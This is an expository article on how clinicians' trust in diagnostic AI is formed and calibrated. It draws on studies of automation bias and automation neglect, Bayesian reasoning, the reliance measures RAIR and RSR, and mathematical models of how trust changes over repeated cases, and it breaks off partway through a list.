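# How clinicians' trust in diagnostic AI is formed, updated and calibrated over repeated cases

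## What it means to trust a diagnostic AI

Diagnostic AI is software that suggests a diagnosis, flags a finding or gives the probability of a disease. A clinician who uses it must decide, for each patient, how far to believe its output. Some outputs are wrong, and usually nothing on the screen shows which ones. Researchers in medicine, psychology and engineering study how clinicians form this judgment and how experience changes it. They also study whether designers can improve it by showing additional information, such as the AI's confidence, the reasons for its output or the sources that support it.

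This question is becoming more practical as more physicians use AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians, and 72% of those who answered the question used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who did not know which tools their practice offered.) Only 17% used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care. These uses can overlap, since a physician who looks up the standard of care for a set of symptoms is close to asking for a diagnosis.

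### What the clinician sees

A diagnostic AI may show several kinds of output on one screen. For *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024), Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues gave 20 Dutch radiologists a prototype for reading chest CT scans. It marked each suspected lung nodule, a small spot that may or may not be cancer, and showed a label of benign or malignant beside a confidence figure with a small bar icon. Half the radiologists also saw the nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location as an explanation of the label. A large language model, an AI trained on text, gives a written answer instead. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, describes the ability to explain a diagnosis in ordinary language as a key strength of these models.

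A diagnostic AI's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. If an AI with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% reads 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a lung nodule, it flags 95 of the nodules and misses 5 (false negatives). It also flags 90 of the 900 clear X-rays (false positives). The radiologist therefore has much more reason to believe a clear result than a flag, because 810 of the 815 clear results are correct, while only about half of the 185 flags point to a real nodule.

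### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A diagnostic AI's trustworthiness is how often it is right, and for which patients. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In diagnosis, trust is the clinician's expectation that the AI will be right. Reliance is what the clinician then does with the output, whether following it, partly following it or rejecting it.

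Lee and See took the distinction between attitude and action from social psychology, where beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behavior if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A doctor may trust a tool but have no time to open it, or doubt a tool but follow it anyway because she doubts herself more. A similar distinction applies to trustworthiness. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a review of thirty years of research, separates a system's actual reliability from the reliability its users perceive. It criticizes the division of research between computer scientists, who study actual reliability, and human-factors researchers, who study perceived reliability, rarely on the same task.

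An experiment from October 2026 shows that a trust rating cannot stand in for a measure of behavior. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, had 59 nurses and 9 physicians judge 21 written cases each, with an AI recommendation that was wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on a seven-point trust scale. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones, so they could tell the difference to some degree. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones. Ratings and decisions diverged in this way even though the trust scale included a question on how likely participants were to act on the advice. The percentages themselves will not carry over to a ward,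 because the participants came from a paid online panel and no hospital would tolerate an AI that is wrong more often than right.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) counted both in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. Their 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, with and without an AI that laid a heatmap over suspicious tissue. Overreliance occurred in 20 decisions, in which an endoscopist who had been right without the AI switched to its wrong answer. Underreliance was much more common. In 165 decisions, 16% of the total, the endoscopist ended up wrong although the AI was right. In 154 of these the endoscopist kept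 a mistaken first answer, and in the other 11 the endoscopist gave up a correct one.

Part of that imbalance arose because the AI was right in 880 of the 1,034 decisions, which left many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. In interviews afterwards, endoscopists often had no specific reason for disregarding the AI beyond a sense that it "did not feel right". Clinicians also did poorly when they rejected the AI's diagnosis in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study. They did so in 104 of 499 disagreements, and their own final answer was correct in only 33 of those 104.

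Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, is one cause of overreliance. Researchers first described it in aviation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested for it in 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The evidence against the wrong suggestions was in the images they were all reading. The researchers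 staged both the flawless start and the frequent errors that followed, so the review is right to warn against treating the size of the drop as an estimate for real clinics.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists looked less often, and for less time, at cases where the AI had missed a cancer. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and their eye movements may help explain why.

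### Two things called calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. Confidence calibration means that the AI's stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of the findings it rates as 80% likely to be cancer, about 80% are cancer. Calibrated trust means that the clinician's expectation of the AI matches how reliable it is for the kind of case at hand.

A clinician's trust in an AI can be badly off even when the AI's confidence is well calibrated. In the CT prototype of Ewals and colleagues, the confidence figure beside a malignant label was the probability that a nodule with that label really was malignant, and the "high confidence" setting stood for a probability of 0.38. If that figure is exact, the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, and 38 of every 100 nodules with a malignant label and a high-confidence icon are cancers. A radiologist who notices the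 label and the icon but skips the number may expect cancer nearly every time, and so trust the AI far too much. Conversely, a clinician who has learned how often an overconfident tool fails can, in principle, ignore its numbers and trust it to the right degree.

A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore no evidence of calibration. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have to compare trust ratings with the AI's performance on the specific cases people saw. They studied 418 members of the British public, not clinicians.

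### Where the idea came from

The concept of calibrated trust predates modern medical AI and comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* attributes the first study centered on trust in automation to Muir, who in 1987 proposed a model for calibrating people's reliance on decision aids. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, a paper on automated driving, still uses Muir's definition of calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do.

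In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, "disuse" is neglecting it, and "abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who have to work with the result. They argued that disuse often starts with false alarms, because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. In the X-ray example, if 10 of the 1,000 X-rays show a nodule instead of 100, the same AI produces 99 false flags for 9 or 10 true ones. A radiologist who begins to ignore the flags is right that most are false, but will sooner or later ignore a true one.

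Lee and See drew a graph with the automation's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. Above it is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Their examples came from industry: the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, while operators in some paper mills refused automated controllers that could have helped them.

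A position on that graph is only part of their account, which gives appropriate trust three properties:

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an AI is right on 95% of large nodules and 65% of faint ones, and a radiologist's trust moves only between 82% and 78%, resolution is poor.
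- Specificity is about what the trust attaches to. A radiologist with high functional specificity trusts the AI's detection of nodules and its estimate of malignancy to different degrees, as each deserves, instead of holding one opinion of the whole product. With high temporal specificity, trust also changes when the situation does, for instance when a hospital installs a scanner whose images the AI handles badly.

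A single overall level of trust in an AI, even if it is accurate, does not help a clinician decide which cases to check. Let *p(x)* be the AI's chance of being right on cases of type *x*, and *T(x)* the clinician's trust in it on those cases. Suppose half the nodules a radiologist reads are large and half are faint, and the AI is right on 95% of the large ones and 65% of the faint ones, or 80% on average. If she expects 80% for every nodule, her average *T* equals the average *p*, and she looks perfectly calibrated. But her trust is 15 points too low for the large nodules and 15 points too high for the faint ones. Because she trusts the AI equally on both, she has no reason to look harder at the faint ones, where a second look is most useful.

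### The argument for showing more

How could a clinician come by trust that varies correctly from case to case? A common answer is to show how sure the AI is and why. In an interview with RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons, as remedies for automation bias. Roser and colleagues think explanations and live confidence scores could win over endoscopists who resist the AI. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 study in which clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong, likewise ends with plans to add certainty cues. Written out in full, the argument behind these proposals has five premises:

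1. The AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and its explanations and cited sources give a true picture of what supports the output.
2. Clinicians notice this information, understand it and adjust their trust to it case by case, so that their trust becomes calibrated.
3. Clinicians with calibrated trust follow the AI when it is right and resist it when it is wrong.
4. Reliance of this kind makes the final diagnosis more accurate.
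5. More accurate diagnoses make care safer for patients.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose a similar sequence as a framework for evaluating clinical AI. It starts with the system's characteristics, moves to the clinician's response and ends with patient safety. They based this conceptual framework on a review of 52 publications and have not yet tested it.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that most explanation methods make a system seem more interpretable than it is. If so, premise 1 is false however sensibly clinicians behave. Premise 2 looks less secure after a CT experiment in which Ewals and colleagues expected explanations to raise radiologists' trust but found that it fell. A questionnaire score cannot show whether the lower trust was better or worse calibrated. Premise 3 is in doubt because participants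 in a study by Choudhury and colleagues trusted wrong advice less but still accepted half of it.

Premise 4 has a simpler limit, because resisting the AI does not help a clinician who has no better answer. In 79 of the endoscopy decisions, the AI was wrong and the endoscopist was wrong both before and after seeing its output. On premise 5, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, scored residents separately on the BI-RADS category and on the plan for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where the AI's estimate was wrong but the resident still chose the right category, the resident changed the plan to fit the AI's error.

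## When following the AI is the right decision

When deciding whether to follow the AI, a clinician does not know whether its output is right. She therefore cannot literally meet the description of calibrated trust in Premise 3, which is to follow the AI when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. She can only work out how probable the disease is, given what she and the AI have each found, and act on that probability. She can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

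### Bayes' rule for one patient

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1:4 mean one chance that the patient has the disease for every four that the patient does not, which is a probability of 20%. The strength of the AI's finding is its likelihood ratio: how many times more often the AI produces that finding in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The clinician multiplies the two:

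odds after seeing the AI = own odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray and puts the odds of a nodule at 1:4. The AI then flags a nodule, and its flags have a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8:4, or 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. Multiplying by a ratio below 1 lowers the probability. For an AI with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a flag has a ratio of 9.5 (95% divided by 10%), and a clear result has a ratio of about 0.06 (5% divided by 90%).

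Whether a radiologist should follow up when the probability of a nodule is 67% depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a nodule is twice as bad as following up a harmless spot, follow-up is worthwhile once the probability passes 33%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Since 67% is above both thresholds, she should follow up in either case. One in three of these patients will have no nodule, but those errors do not mean that she trusted the AI too much.

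A radiologist can depart from the rule by giving the AI the wrong weight. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition, so the logarithm of her new odds is the logarithm of her own odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If she gives the AI half its proper weight, she adds only half the logarithm of 8. This multiplies her odds by 2.8, the square root of 8, and she ends at 41% instead of 67%.

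She can also count the same evidence twice. The ratio of 8 is correct only if the AI's flag is independent of what she saw, but she and the AI have read the same image, and a smudge that made her suspicious may well have triggered the AI too. The correct ratio is how often the AI flags X-rays that look suspicious to her and have a nodule, divided by how often it flags those that look suspicious to her but have none. Suppose that across all patients the AI flags 80% of X-rays with a nodule and 10% of those without, which gives the ratio of 8. Among the X-rays that look suspicious to her, it flags 90% of those with a nodule and 30% of those without. The ratio is then 3, the odds become 3:4, and the probability of a nodule is 43%.

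So a radiologist who raises her estimate from 20% to a little over 40% may have given the AI far too little weight or almost exactly the right amount. An observer cannot tell which without knowing how much her evidence overlaps with the AI's.

### What radiologists did with an AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment that could separate the two. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system trained on about 224,000 X-rays, which uses only the image to estimate the probability of each possible finding. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw these probabilities and, separately, whether they saw the patient's clinical history. For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability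 that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Sixty-eight of them read the same patients' X-rays both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's estimates changed.

The researchers set the reference answer by averaging the probability estimates of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. Most chest findings have no definitive test, so "accuracy" in this study means agreement with that expert panel.

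The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. (The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher probability to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it.) A statistical model that combined the radiologists' readings with the AI's output as well as possible reached 0.88, so using both could have improved accuracy. Seeing the AI's output narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but on average it did not make them more accurate, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought them 4% closer to the panel.

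The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, and worse when it gave one in the middle of the scale. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This pattern is incompatible with Bayes' rule, because more information never makes a person who applies the rule with correct beliefs do worse on average.

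To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, the researchers fitted a version of the rule with two adjustable weights:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(own odds)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists' weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. With these weights, the radiologist in the nodule example would move from 20% to 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias. Their model fitted far better when it did not adjust the AI's likelihood ratio for the overlap between the two readings, which means that radiologists treated the AI's output as independent of what they had seen themselves.

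*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a 2026 conference report on a talk by study co-author Rajpurkar, attributes the missing gain to automation neglect. That can only be part of the reason, because a radiologist who moves her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still improves it. Neglecting the overlap is more dangerous because it can move her estimate in the wrong direction.

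In an invented example, one patient in ten has a certain finding, and a shadow appears on the X-rays of everyone who has it and of one in eight people who do not. A radiologist sees the shadow and raises her odds of the finding from 1:9 to 8:9, or 47%. The AI reports 31%, based on the same shadow and some reassuring details that she missed. If she has no information that the AI lacks, she should lower her estimate to 31%. But 31% is three times the usual rate of 10%, so if she treats it as separate evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4, she will multiply her odds by 4 and reach 78%. Even if she gave the AI as little weight as the radiologists in the study did, her estimate would rise to 56%.

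In 22.5% of the assessments, the AI's output pointed one way on its own and the opposite way once the researchers accounted for the radiologist's reading. Seeing the AI's output made the radiologists less accurate in those assessments.

The researchers then asked who should read which X-ray. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 and the AI's at nothing, and considered a range of costs for a missed finding. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than with a radiologist who could see its output. When it was unsure, radiologists did better without it. For airspace opacity, the finding they analyzed most closely, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases if a missed finding was costly enough, mostly without the AI. The researchers conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

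This advice is for people who make these two errors, and the researchers say it applies unless the mistakes can be corrected. When the same calculation is done for an ideal Bayesian radiologist, many more cases go to the radiologist and the AI together. Results also varied between individuals, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. CheXpert dates from 2019 and showed them a number without reasons, so Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for generative AI.

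### Assisted physicians and the AI alone

Experiments with large language models have since tested both parts of that advice: that clinicians often do better without the AI than with it, and that where the AI is good, it does better alone.

The first trials gave little evidence that physicians working with AI do better than AI alone. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) review the main ones in *AI Consilium*. In a 2024 randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4, then a leading model, did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. When the same group tested decisions about patient care in 2025, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone.

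In a later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues changed how clinicians and the AI worked together. In their system, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% accurate when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Withholding the AI would clearly have been a mistake here, but as Bokov and colleagues note, this trial did not show that the collaboration beat the AI alone either.

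The trial also shows how a workflow can create overlapping evidence. When the AI came second, it was given the clinician's diagnoses and tended to repeat them, despite instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it came second and 3% of those where it came first. Agreement from an AI that was given the clinician's answer provides less new evidence, so its likelihood ratio is closer to 1. A clinician who treats that agreement as an independent second opinion makes the same mistake as the radiologists.

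AI assistance also helped physicians plan treatment and follow-up. The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomized comparison in which 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. The researchers scored each plan against a list of actions that specialists had rated as appropriate or harmful. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 scored higher than those with conventional resources, but lower than many AI systems working alone. Those who used the assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans.

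If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 as they used it. This result was calculated afterwards, and no physician worked that way. It shows that the physicians knew useful things the AI had left out. But two incomplete plans are easier to combine than two conflicting diagnoses. A physician can add the AI's recommendations to her own plan, whereas if she thinks a nodule is benign and the AI classifies it as malignant, she has to choose one diagnosis.

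A physician's choice between her own diagnosis and the AI's should depend partly on how accurate each is, and on some cases the gap is now very wide. An August 2026 overview in Medical Economics describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists, tested on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%. The test didn't include physicians using the AI, so it doesn't show how accurate the two would be together. But when the gap is that wide, a physician's own answer deserves little weight if it conflicts with the AI's, unless she has evidence that the AI lacks. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of a JAMA article, concludes that supervision by a physician may sometimes lower accuracy.

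Trials with written cases tend to favor the AI because the physician and the AI read the same text, which contains all the facts, so the physician has no evidence of her own. With a real patient she usually has some, such as how the patient looks and moves, or a relative's remark that nobody wrote down. In the X-ray experiment, seeing a clinical history that CheXpert could not see made radiologists more accurate. Their readings also contained information that the AI's probability did not. The case for relying on the AI alone is therefore strongest when its input contains everything relevant, and written-case trials cannot show how often that is true in a hospital.

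Newer evidence goes against the claim that clinicians often do better without the AI. Bokov and colleagues cite 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with a language model outperform clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though the effects vary widely and publication bias may inflate them. A written answer may be easier to use than a bare probability because it can name a disease the clinician had not thought of. The language models are also much stronger than CheXpert, which could explain the better results too. The trials do not distinguish between these explanations.

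### Pathologists who switched to a wrong answer

An AI can improve clinicians' average performance and still cause errors that they would not have made without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 28 pathology experts, most of them with over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumor cells. Genetic tests on a tumor need a minimum share of tumor cells to be reliable, which is 25% for one common method. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

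With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the time limit. In 67 of the 560 assisted decisions, the expert switched to the AI's answer on whether an image was above or below 25%. Of these switches, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. The 38 harmful switches, as a share of all assisted decisions, give the study's automation bias rate of 7%.

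Estimates improved even though harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones. This can happen because a large improvement far from the 25% threshold changes no one's classification, while a slight worsening near it can. For a patient whose genetic test depends on the threshold, a switch matters more than the accuracy of the estimate. Some of the 38 switches might have happened without the AI, since experts do not always give the same answer twice. It is unknown how many, because the study had no group that read the images a second time unaided.

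The experts made 19 harmful switches with the time limit and 19 without it. The average error was larger under time pressure (27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4), but this difference is weak evidence because the switches were few and varied widely. There is firmer evidence that the experts moved further toward the AI's estimate when they were short of time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

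Rosbach and colleagues interpret this pull toward the AI as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has just seen, but there is little evidence that the experts gave it too much weight. If two estimates are independent and equally good, the best response is to average them, and a value near 0.5 is close to that. The experts also moved toward the AI, though less, on images where its estimate was worse than their own. This made their estimates less accurate, but it was a mistake in the Bayesian sense only if they could have seen from the image that the AI was wrong.

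The 7% rate is also hard to compare with rates from other studies. It is a share of all decisions, so, as in the endoscopy study, it depends on how often the AI gives bad advice. With a better AI, the rate would fall even if the experts were just as easy to mislead.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that solve this problem by counting only the cases in which a given outcome was possible. Both require the clinician to answer before and after seeing the AI's output.

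- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which she switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which she kept her own answer.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) applied both measures to 223 dermatologists. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers made the AI right on 19 images and wrong on 5 chosen at random, and told the dermatologists it was about 80% accurate.

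In 1,384 decisions the dermatologist was first wrong and the AI was right, and in 139 of these the dermatologist switched:

RAIR = 139 / 1,384 = 10.0%

In 569 decisions the dermatologist was first right and the AI was wrong, and in 487 of these the dermatologist kept the right answer:

RSR = 487 / 569 = 85.6%

In the other 82 decisions, the dermatologist gave up a correct answer. These are 1.5% of all 5,352 decisions, but 14.4% of those in which the dermatologist was initially right and the AI was wrong.

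Neither RAIR nor RSR means much without the other. A clinician who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who always ignores it has the reverse. One who switches to the AI's answer in a random 30% of disagreements has a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. The two add up to 100% for anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, and a higher sum shows some ability to do so.

The sum was 95.6% for the dermatologists. They switched in 10.0% of the cases where switching would have corrected them and in 14.4% of the cases where it would have made them wrong. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted an undecided answer in the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist could lose a correct answer by becoming unsure. Küper and colleagues also measured how far answers moved toward the AI's rating across all images, and by that measure the dermatologists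 responded slightly more to correct advice than to incorrect advice. Neither result suggests that the dermatologists were good at spotting the AI's errors.

A high RSR may seem safer than a high score on the other measure. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how different ways of responding to the AI would have performed on the same decisions.

| Response to the AI | RAIR | RSR | Correct final answers |
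|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 0% | 100% | 63.9% |
| What the dermatologists did | 10.0% | 85.6% | 64.9% |
| Always adopt the AI's answer | 100% | 0% | 79.2% |
| Choose correctly whenever only one is right | 100% | 100% | 89.8% |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose by one percentage point with the AI's help, but would have risen by fifteen if they had always copied its answer. In about a tenth of the decisions both they and the AI were wrong, so even perfect judgment about when to follow the AI would not have brought their accuracy to 100%.

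Bayes' rule suggests that the dermatologists could have known it was better to switch. Suppose a dermatologist is right 64% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time. The chance that only the AI is right is 0.80 × 0.36, or 0.288, and the chance that only she is right is 0.20 × 0.64, or 0.128. When only one of them is right, the odds therefore favor the AI by 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. In the study, the AI was right in 71% of such cases. So without a strong reason for her own answer, a dermatologist should have switched, but the dermatologists switched in 11% of these cases.

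This calculation is simple because the researchers chose at random which cases the AI got wrong. Real systems tend to fail on unusual or poor images, which the clinician may also find difficult, so their errors overlap with hers and the result changes. A dermatologist in a clinic can also touch the lesion and ask how long it has been there, which would justify more confidence in her own judgment than a photograph does.

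### Why simpler measures are not enough

Studies often report how much clinicians say they trust an AI, how often they agree with it, or how often they override it. These measures are easier to obtain than RAIR and RSR, but none of them can show whether clinicians relied on the AI appropriately.

The dermatologists who reported more trust on a questionnaire had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they accepted more good advice and more bad advice. They were more willing to follow the AI in general, but no better at choosing when to follow it. Trust was also a weak predictor. The paper reports that trust explained 24% of the variation in RAIR, but its test statistic implies about 6%.

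Agreement is also misleading, because much of it has nothing to do with the AI. The dermatologists' final answers matched a correct recommendation in 2,986 decisions, but in 2,847 of these they had given the right answer before they saw the recommendation. An agreement rate counts all 2,986 as if the AI had influenced them, so it will be high whenever the cases are easy, even if the clinicians never look at the output.

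Override rates measure how often clinicians reject the AI's diagnosis, but not whether they were right to reject it. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and two clinicians each override it 20 times. One rejects all 20 of its errors, while the other rejects 20 correct diagnoses and accepts every error. Both have an override rate of 20%, but when they follow the AI, the first is always right and the second is wrong a quarter of the time. Similarly, a fall in a hospital's override rate from 20% to 10% could mean that the AI has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it.

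RAIR and RSR avoid these problems, but they judge each decision by its outcome, which the clinician could not know. The radiologist who follows up at a 67% probability of a nodule makes the right decision for every such patient. But one in three of those patients will have no nodule, and if she first judged the image clear, following up in those cases lowers her RSR. Even a perfect Bayesian would therefore usually score below 100% on both measures. The ratios also treat every decision as a choice between two answers, so they miss a sensible shift in estimated probability from 20% to 43% that crosses no decision threshold.

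For these reasons, the ratios are most useful for comparing groups who see the same cases and the same AI outputs under different conditions, such as with and without cited sources that support the AI's answer. They are much harder to obtain in ordinary practice. A hospital that records only whether clinicians accepted the AI's suggestion cannot calculate either ratio, because it has no record of what they would have said without the suggestion.

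## Models of trust that changes with each case

The examples of Bayes' rule above assumed that the radiologist knows how strong the AI's evidence is. A clinician with a new tool has to estimate how often it is right from the cases she works through, and her estimate changes as they accumulate. Since the early 1990s, researchers have modeled this process, mostly for people who supervise machines. They represent trust as a number that rises when the machine succeeds and falls when it fails.

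### A juice plant with faulty pumps

In 1992 Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Yang, Schemanske and Searle recount in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) that a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

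Lee and Moray fitted an equation that predicts trust on each trial from trust on the trial before, the size of any fault and the plant's performance. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted it for fighter pilots and give the original values, rounded here:

trust now = 0.57 × trust before − 0.74 × fault now + 0.30 × fault before + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance before

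Performance ranges from 0 to 100. The fault is 0 when the pump works and 1 to 4 when it does not, depending on how far the pump departs from its setting.

If the plant runs without faults at a performance of 80, trust settles at about 9.1. A single fault of size 4 cuts it to 6.2, if the plant's performance does not drop. On the next trial, with the pump working again, trust rises to 8.6, and it returns to about 9.1 over several more trials. If the fault continues instead, trust keeps falling and settles at about 5.

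People's use of a machine depends on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the machine. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports further experiments with the simulated plant, in which operators also said how confident they were in their own manual control. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's general leaning toward manual or automatic control together explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. A later model by Gao and Lee defines preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence. Under this model, a specialist who trusts a diagnostic AI as much as a resident does will rely on it less if she is more confident in her own reading.

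Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, object that Lee and Moray's equation may apply only to Lee and Moray's experiment, because it needs measures of faults and performance from the plant they used. The equation also lowers predicted trust by the same number of points for a fault of a given size, whether it is the first or the hundredth the operator has seen, and its predictions can fall outside the 1 to 10 range.

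### Trust as a tally of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, replaced the equation with two running totals. One total, α, stands for a person's evidence that the machine succeeds, and the other, β, for the evidence that it fails. Trust is the share of the evidence that is favorable:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds *w_s* to α, and each failure adds *w_f* to β. Four numbers therefore describe each person: the two weights, and the values of α and β before the first case, which reflect the person's general attitude to such machines.

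The two totals also define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. Its average is α/(α + β), and it becomes narrower as the totals grow. If both weights are 1, the updating rule is Bayes' rule for someone learning a fixed but unknown success rate.

Suppose a radiologist starts with α = 6 and β = 4 and weights each failure three times as heavily as a success (*w_s* = 1, *w_f* = 3). The AI is right on her first nine cases and wrong on the tenth.

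| Point in time | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first case | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| After nine successes | 15 | 4 | 0.79 |
| After one failure | 15 | 7 | 0.68 |

She would then need twelve successes in a row to regain the trust that one failure cost. Guo and Yang chose this model because it reproduces three patterns from earlier experiments:

- Continuity means that trust after a case depends on trust before it. In the model, each case only adds to the existing totals.
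- Negativity bias means that failures move trust more than successes do. When the radiologist's trust is 0.79, a failure lowers it by 0.11, while another success would raise it by 0.01.
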